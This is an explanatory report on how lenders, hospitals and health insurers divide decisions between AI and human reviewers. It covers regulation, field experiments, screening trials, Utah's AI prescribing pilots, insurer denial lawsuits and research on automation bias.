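Override logs don't record every use of staff discretion. For high-risk borrowers, one American car lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value. Its underwriters approved a cluster of risky loans at or just under that limit. These loans complied with the policy, so the underwriters didn't need to request an exception.

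### A corporate application

Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank for a revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. A relationship banker learns about the business, and an analyst enters its accounts into a standard format, which bankers call "spreading". A model generates a suggested risk rating. The bankers write a credit memorandum proposing the interest rate, the collateral and the covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. A credit officer challenges the proposal, and for a large loan a credit committee approves, changes or rejects it.

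The bank also applies policy rules. It may, for instance, limit its total lending to one industry and require the committee to approve any exception. Staff can override the suggested risk rating. A better rating may lead to a lower interest rate and less frequent monitoring, so a banker who wants to win the deal has a reason to argue for one. Banks therefore usually want someone outside the sales team to approve any override.

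AI can now do much of the preparation for a lending decision. It may have spread the accounts, rated the borrower and compared it with similar companies before the banker picks up the phone, according to The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026). It can also draft the memorandum. The article argues that the credit file still has to show "that someone who understood this borrower made this decision".

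This is mainly because other people will rely on the file later. Suppose the manufacturer defaults after losing its largest customer. The employee who tries to recover the money needs to know whether the bank expected that risk and took a guarantee from the owner to cover it, or never considered it. Bank examiners and other lenders that bought part of the loan may ask the same question. An AI-written summary could accurately list 20 risks without explaining which ones mattered or why the bank accepted them.

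The number of cases matters too. A consumer lender can defend an automatic decision with data from thousands of similar loans. A bank may have only a handful of loans to manufacturers of this size with one dominant customer, so it has to defend its decision on the facts of the case. The Legal 500 cites no law requiring a person to approve a corporate loan, and SR 26-2, the American guidance on models, doesn't require it either.

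A bank can also let AI influence these decisions without deciding to. The Legal 500 describes a bank that buys a tool to put borrowers' accounts into a standard format. The tool then starts flagging possible covenant breaches and drafting parts of the credit memorandum, and staff start changing risk ratings in line with its output. Nobody has updated the credit policy or tested the tool for these uses. The committee still votes on each loan, but its members may not know how much of what they read came from software.

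AI alerts can also create legal risk after the bank makes the loan. If a tool flags in March that the manufacturer is running short of cash and the bank does nothing until September, the dated alert could become evidence in a lawsuit, though it doesn't by itself prove that the bank legally knew about the problem or had a duty to act. The bank still needs to record who reviewed the alert and what they decided. Too many false alarms can also lead staff to ignore important alerts.

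*Why a hybrid approach works best for AI in credit risk modelling* (Lu, 2026), a comment article for Risk.net, says AI helps models use more than quarterly reports, but it also includes a chief risk officer's view that governance limits full automation. One opinion is weak evidence about banks in general, though it resembles what British firms told the Bank of England in 2025, when they were more worried about demonstrating control over AI than about any particular rule.

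### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to explain refusals but doesn't require a person to make them. A lender that refuses a consumer must either give specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the second option, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer, according to the wording quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

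The reasons a lender gives for a refusal must be the main ones. Under the regulation, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. "Your debts are too high for your income" could be an adequate reason if it is true. This requirement limits which models a lender can use, because the lender has to identify what caused each refusal. Adding an underwriter doesn't solve the problem if the underwriter followed the score and can't explain it.

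The regulation also covers business borrowers, with looser procedures for those with more than $1 million in annual revenue. The lender may tell these businesses of a refusal orally or in writing within a reasonable time, according to the official commentary of the consumer finance regulator, the CFPB. They generally have to ask in writing for the reasons. A bank whose model can't produce specific reasons therefore has a problem with corporate loans too.

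The regulation changed on July 21, 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) don't affect refusal notices. The most relevant change removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the Act by using a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. A model that applies the same rules to everyone now carries less risk under the Act. Letting underwriters use discretion still carries the risk of intentional discrimination, for example if they make exceptions for white applicants but not for similar Black applicants. The change could therefore make full automation somewhat more attractive to American lenders.

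Some states add their own rules. Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Legal 500, it gives people rights to notice, explanation, correction and human review when companies use automated technology for important decisions about them, including loans. The law has exceptions and doesn't treat a corporate loan as a consumer loan. But it may matter if the manufacturer's owner personally guarantees the loan and the bank uses AI to assess the owner's finances.

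### Human review in the European Union

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, has applied since November 20, 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer can request human intervention if the lender used automated processing of personal data to assess whether they could repay. The consumer can:

- get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
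- give their own point of view
- ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

A lender that refuses an application also has to tell the consumer if it used automated processing, and explain how to contest the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 and many "buy now, pay later" agreements, but not mortgages.

The directive's right to request a review applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing. Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Court of Justice interpreted in the SCHUFA case, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender can therefore avoid Article 22 by having an underwriter genuinely consider each score, but the applicant can still request a review under the directive, which removes some of the legal benefit of adding a token reviewer.

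The directive doesn't require a person to examine every application. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 100,000 people a year, 3% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. Those reviews would take 1,500 hours of staff time a year, compared with 50,000 hours to review every refusal. Applicants who don't ask, because they don't understand the notice or try another lender instead, would get no human review.

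Member states had until November 2025 to pass national laws putting the directive into effect and to decide on penalties, so enforcement can vary by country. The directive can't by itself impose duties on a private lender. In a country that was late to pass its law, a refused applicant might therefore have to rely on the GDPR.

### Does discretion improve lending?

Two large field experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether people improve credit decisions. In the first, which began in 2013, the American car lender with the 125% limit randomly assigned each application to its software or to a human underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the loans underwritten by software were 10.2% more profitable than those underwritten by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

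These are relative differences. Slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021 show that the software raised profit by 2.7 percentage points, from 26.4% of the amount invested, and reduced defaults by 1.6 percentage points. The lender had assigned about 2 million applications, which led to roughly 140,000 loans. Part of the extra profit came from the software charging borrowers interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher on average. The experiment therefore shows that automation benefited the lender, but not necessarily its customers.

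The software and staff performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software did better on complex ones. This contradicts the usual assumption that software should handle the easy cases and people the difficult ones. The difference was especially large near the 125% limit. Just below it, loans the software underwrote had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those staff underwrote.

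Underwriters had an incentive to accept these loans. They competed with other lenders for each loan and tried to maximise a monthly commission, according to a 2020 draft by Jansen and colleagues. A low interest rate helped them win a loan, even if it made that loan less profitable for their employer. The lender sent more applications to the software later in the study, as managers grew more confident in it.

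The second experiment produced a result more favourable to people. In a 2020 journal article, Costello, Down and Mehta reported an experiment with Credit2B, a company that recommends credit limits to suppliers. They randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a "slider" that let staff raise or lower the model's recommended limit. The others saw only the recommendation. Some firms in the study already let staff depart from the recommendation, so the experiment tested whether *more* discretion helped.

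Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model but didn't increase their total lending. They typically made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. According to the 2019 version by Costello and colleagues, late payments fell 13% more at these suppliers than at the others. The benefit came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, which the model had little information about. For listed companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, extra discretion made no detectable difference.

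The evidence has several weaknesses. The follow-up lasted only two months, and many of the "defaults" were payments up to 30 days late. The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare, although they ran a separate analysis to check their choice. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

The car lender compared software with people working without it, while the Credit2B experiment compared a model with the same model plus more human discretion. A person can be worse than a model overall and still improve its decisions by correcting a few of its errors. The people in the two experiments also had different information. A supplier deals with its customers repeatedly and may know that one is about to win a large order, while a car underwriter usually sees a stranger's application.

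Both the Credit2B suppliers and the car underwriters made riskier decisions when they had a reason to care about something other than repayment. In the Credit2B experiment, extra discretion led to worse payment performance among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But orders also grew more at the suppliers with the slider, so some may have deliberately accepted more risk to win sales. The car underwriters took similar risks to win loans.

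*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It examined small-business loans at a lender whose loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, such as knowledge of a firm's prospects that was not in its accounts, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the loans may explain part of the pattern.

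In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when prompted to question the AI's recommendation instead of automatically accepting it, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

### When the economy changes suddenly

Both experiments ran in fairly stable conditions. Khoei studied what happened to American car loans when the pandemic began. At Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance that software underwrote a loan jumped at certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and below these scores were otherwise similar, so comparing them helped isolate the effect of automation.

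Khoei found no significant difference in defaults before the pandemic. Afterwards, automated loans were an estimated 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years, a gap more than five times the sample's average default rate of 2.7%. The estimate applies only to borrowers for whom the threshold determined who underwrote the loan, so it is weak evidence about car loans in general. In a broader comparison, three-year default rates at fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that used both software and staff, though the two groups of lenders had different customers.

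Human underwriters approved smaller loans with shorter terms after the pandemic began. Khoei thinks they recognised that government support had temporarily inflated credit scores and that workers in some industries were likely to lose their jobs. The software needed new repayment data before it could adjust, and the gap narrowed over the following years.

Lenders need to hire people who understand credit before a crisis begins. During the pandemic, lenders that used both software and underwriters reduced the share of decisions they automated by only 2.6 percentage points, probably because their underwriters were already busy and new ones took time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to take over.

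## How do hospitals and health insurers divide it?

American patients usually depend on a clinician to decide what care they need and an insurer to decide whether to pay for it. AI now contributes to both decisions, though a person usually makes the final decision in each case. A hospital doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis protects the patient from the AI's mistakes, while an insurance company doctor who checks a recommended denial is supposed to protect the patient from the insurer, which saves money whenever it refuses to pay.

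### Why the clinician usually signs

The simplest reason is licensing. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Similar laws cover diagnosis and surgery. A hospital that let software prescribe on its own would usually break the law, however accurate the software was.

Under malpractice law, the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any harm it causes, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Doctors who carry that risk want to make the decision themselves, even though mock jurors have been harsh on doctors who overrule a correct AI.

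The third reason is how manufacturers get their products authorised. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, and most as aids to a clinician. A company that sells its software as an aid doesn't have to prove that the software is safe when nobody checks its output. A hospital that then removed the radiologist would be using the software in a way the FDA had never assessed.

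Some software avoids device regulation if a clinician can check its reasoning. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support tools from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency applies the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It can't analyse medical images, for example, so a tool that reads mammograms is always a device. The fourth criterion requires that software let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them (statutory wording quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy).

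If a tool recommends a lower dose of a drug and displays the patient's kidney results and the guideline it applied, a pharmacist can check both and disagree. If it displayed only the new dose, the pharmacist would have to trust it or work out the dose independently. A tool that shows its basis could fall outside device regulation, while one that shows only the dose probably couldn't, so developers have a commercial reason to design software around a clinician's review.

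The exclusion is harder to use in emergencies. According to National Law Review, the FDA considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician could really review the recommendation. A nurse with two minutes to respond to an alarm can't read through the evidence behind it. But Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

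The 2026 guidance also relaxed the requirement that software outside device regulation offer a list of options. Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Clinicians had to choose from a list but can accept a single recommendation with a click, so the agency is relying more on their willingness to check it. The criterion concerns what the software makes possible, so a developer can satisfy it even if most users never open the explanation.

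### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that AI can take over much of the work while doctors keep the decision comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the national screening programme. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading.

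The software, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read each examination scoring 1 to 9 and two read each one scoring 10. Radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
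|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Almost all of the reduction came from dropping the second reader. If a tenth of examinations score 10 and get two readings, and the rest get one, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

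Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening appointment. They are the trial's most important safety measure because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was no worse than double reading on this measure, and the results, published in January 2026, met that standard. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

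The position paper treats the additional cancers as a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is only moderately convincing, since some small cancers never cause harm. A clear fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence, and a fall in deaths stronger still, but the trial has not shown either.

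Earlier results were also less impressive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard reading found 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the AI hadn't found more cancers by sending more healthy women for tests.

MASAI let the software decide on its own whether a woman's mammogram would get a second reader, but it did not test whether the AI could work alone. In a Norwegian study of past examinations, the Transpara version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the trial's rule, only one radiologist would have read the other 12.9%. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so a hospital that updates the software also changes which women get a second reader.

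Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, divided the work differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its score passed a set threshold, a meeting of radiologists discussed the case even when neither of the first two readers had flagged it. This keeps the two radiologists' opinions independent of the software, but it can't save as much work as removing a reader.

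### An eye test that needs no doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised the first device that gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. The device, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

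The FDA relied on a trial at ten primary care sites. Of 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software identified 173 of them. It also wrongly referred 65 of the other 621. A specialist would have seen those 65 before anyone treated them, but the 25 patients the software missed would have been told to come back in a year.

Despite that high error rate, there is a case for leaving the doctor out, because for many patients the alternative is no test at all. The FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. In a small American trial published in 2024, all the young people offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

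The device's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as intended, and took out malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that primary care doctors can't fairly be held responsible for a diagnosis they aren't qualified to make. In 2019, the American Medical Association also called on developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis. Under this arrangement, nobody has to review each case, but an injured patient can still sue the developer.

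### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further by setting aside some of its licensing rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive regulations for a limited time so that companies can test AI. In January 2026 the state allowed a chatbot made by Doctronic to begin handling prescription renewals. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the chatbot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and passes complicated cases to a doctor.

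The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of the pilot. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, physicians check only a random sample, which Doctronic told Fortune (2026) would be 10%.

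At first, Doctronic could ask to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug. The state later tightened the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve leaving the phase. Even 250 renewals with no errors would support only the claim that the group's error rate is below 1.2%.

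The early results were less clear-cut. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of data, which work out to the following per 1,000 requests.

| AI's recommendation | Physician's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | 65 |
| Send to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Send to a physician | Thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

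The 65 cases matter most, because in the third phase the AI would renew those prescriptions and a doctor would probably never see most of them. In its slides, the State of Utah describes the risks in the disputed cases as generally mild and reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. But physicians agreed with only 91% of the AI's proposed renewals, well below the 99.2% match with clinicians that Doctronic had claimed at launch. Physicians also judged each case from information the AI had collected, so they could have missed anything it didn't ask about.

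In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That addressed the board's concern about the first phase, but not about the later phases, which involve less physician review.

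Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to buy such insurance or insure themselves, and patients keep their usual right to sue. Every prescription lists a licensed physician as the official prescriber, even in the later phases, when that physician may not have seen the request. The software therefore decides whether to issue a prescription and the listed physician answers for it, whereas a doctor who signs a prescription normally does both.

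It isn't clear how a court would divide the blame. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told the law school that courts hadn't settled whether the company would have the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because the question hadn't come before them. The state has since revised the pilot's terms to clarify liability.

It is also unclear how federal law applies. The FDA's exclusion for decision support covers tools for professionals, but Doctronic's chatbot deals directly with patients. Doctronic's executives consider the chatbot part of medical practice, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell AP whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

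In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every renewal, though Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon. Utah gives the pilot's first term as October 2025 to October 2026, and extending it requires a new decision. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme but dropped butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

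Utah has approved a bolder pilot. Since October 5, an app from Nolla Health has been able to assess acne from a face scan and prescribe one of eight creams or gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and then checks at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, that also begin with a clinician checking the AI's work.

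### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Insurers' decisions have led to more litigation. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over software called nH Predict. It compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

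One of them was Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care after 19 days of therapy although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family spent about $150,000 on care before he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict to override patients' doctors, knowing the software was wrong 90% of the time.

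The 90% figure is a weakly supported allegation. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People probably appeal when they have a strong case. Insurers also lose most appeals in general. The health research organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers partly or fully reversed 82% of denials appealed in 2023, whether or not software was involved.

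The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length predicted by the company's nH Predict software. If so, employees formally made recommendations but had little freedom to depart from the algorithm. In October 2024 a Senate subcommittee published company data showing that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase coincided with greater automation, but the subcommittee didn't establish that nH Predict caused it.

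UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and carers what help a patient may need. The company says it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, and that its medical directors make any decision to refuse.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. In its plan documents, UnitedHealth had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and had not mentioned AI. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence. Tunheim did not decide whether the allegations were true, but his ruling shows that insurers can face a lawsuit if they promise a human decision and don't provide one.

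### Cigna's bulk denials

At Cigna, another large insurer, doctors did sign the denials. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx, which checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on the list of those Cigna accepted as grounds to pay for a given test or procedure. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor to reject in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

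A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds, which would explain why Cigna paid doctors to do this.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that it denied nobody care because the reviews took place after treatment. The reviews couldn't deny treatment already given, but patients could still be billed for it, and an unexpected bill may lead a patient to avoid the next test. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to continue. Like Tunheim's ruling, this one decided only whether the claims could proceed.

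A rule simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet can produce thousands of denials for a doctor to approve in batches, so the problem is much the same whether or not PxDx counts as AI.

### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

California responded with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Since January 2025, health insurers there may not let AI deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified professional has to make that judgment after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still use AI to help, but the software can't base its output only on data about groups of patients. Other states followed with narrower or differently worded laws.

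| State | In force since | Limit on insurers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | January 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care over medical necessity |
| Texas (SB 815) | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part |
| Maryland (HB 820) | October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska (LB 77) | January 2026 | AI may not be the only basis for denying, delaying or modifying care over medical necessity |
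| Arizona (HB 2175) | July 2026 | A medical director must individually review each denial over medical necessity |

These limits apply to refusals and still allow software to approve requests, though California's wording is less clear because another sentence reserves any "determination" of medical necessity for a professional. There are good reasons to treat the two decisions differently. A wrong denial can leave a sick person without treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, which already gives insurers a strong reason to look for such mistakes. An automatic approval also follows the judgment of a doctor who has already recommended the treatment, whereas a denial overrules that judgment.

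Reserving only denials for human review is also much cheaper. Medicare Advantage insurers handled nearly 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023 and denied 3.2 million of them, according to KFF. At ten minutes each, reviewing the denials would take about 530,000 hours, while reviewing every request would take more than 8 million. Reviewing every request would also make patients with straightforward requests wait longer for no benefit. However, automatic approvals let through some unnecessary treatment, which can harm patients and raises everyone's premiums.

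The wording of these laws affects how little review an insurer can do. Under Nebraska's law, a company could argue that a doctor's two-second glance means the AI was not the "only" basis for the decision. Arizona's requirement of an individual review more directly addresses batches like Cigna's, but it sets no minimum time. These state laws don't cover most large employers' health plans, which pay claims with the employer's own money and fall under federal law.

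### Medicare's rules and the WISeR pilot

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage take a similar approach. Since January 2024, insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, clarified that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care but must consider the patient's actual condition before ending coverage, not just the prediction. Ending coverage based on a prediction alone is close to the conduct alleged in the nH Predict case, although those patients lost their coverage before the rules took effect.

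CMS is now testing AI in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required advance approval. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began in January 2026 and is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee surgery for arthritis. Software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. Doctors who skip the advance request face a review before Medicare pays them.

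The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves. CMS adjusts their payments for the quality of their decisions, audits them, and lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like. The clinicians who confirm the denials have the licence and legal authority to approve a request that the software has flagged, but their employers still earn more when Medicare pays less.

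## Do human reviewers catch the errors, and is the review worth its cost?

The clinicians in Medicare's pilot can protect patients from the software's mistakes only if they notice them. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors and change some correct answers. Review tends to help when people are better at the task than the AI, and it can make results worse when the AI is better.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

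*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour, provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply fairly directly to companies that do the same.

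The researchers measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On average, then, it would have been better to use only the more accurate of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Two tasks from the same research team, with the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI, show the difference.

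| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The participants were poor at spotting fake reviews, and since they were less accurate than the AI, they must have replaced more of its right answers than its wrong ones. This is a problem for companies because a reviewer becomes more likely to lower the AI's accuracy as the AI improves.

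The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether to approve a loan or deny a claim. Combinations did better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

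| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same. The shortfall is larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that newer AI has made the problem worse. The 2026 figure also comes from only 171 of the update's 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so the newest models are probably missing. Results also varied so much between experiments that a particular company can't use either average to predict its own results.

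In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the cases were tidy summaries, and a doctor with a real patient also has to work out what to ask.

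People may do better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the first meta-analysis, argues that researchers should test whether people can learn to work with AI if they get feedback. An employee who uses the same system for years could learn its weaknesses in a way that a participant in a short experiment can't. But the employee would have to find out which decisions were wrong, which is often impossible when a loan is refused.

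### What happens when the AI is wrong?

Some researchers have planted errors in the AI's advice to see how many of the errors people reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

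| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. It's hard to know whether they would do better at work. They may be more careful with real patients, but nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, which should have made the participants more suspicious than they would be of a system that rarely fails.

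Doctors make similar mistakes with chatbots, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

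That score covers all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did harm only in those three, the drop there was about twice the overall drop. The doctors could ignore the AI's advice, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial was small, and the report is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals who made far better decisions when the AI was right, but were less accurate when it was wrong than they were without AI advice. Some of them would have reached the right answer if they had not seen the AI's, so a reviewer who sees the AI's answer does not provide a fully independent second judgment.

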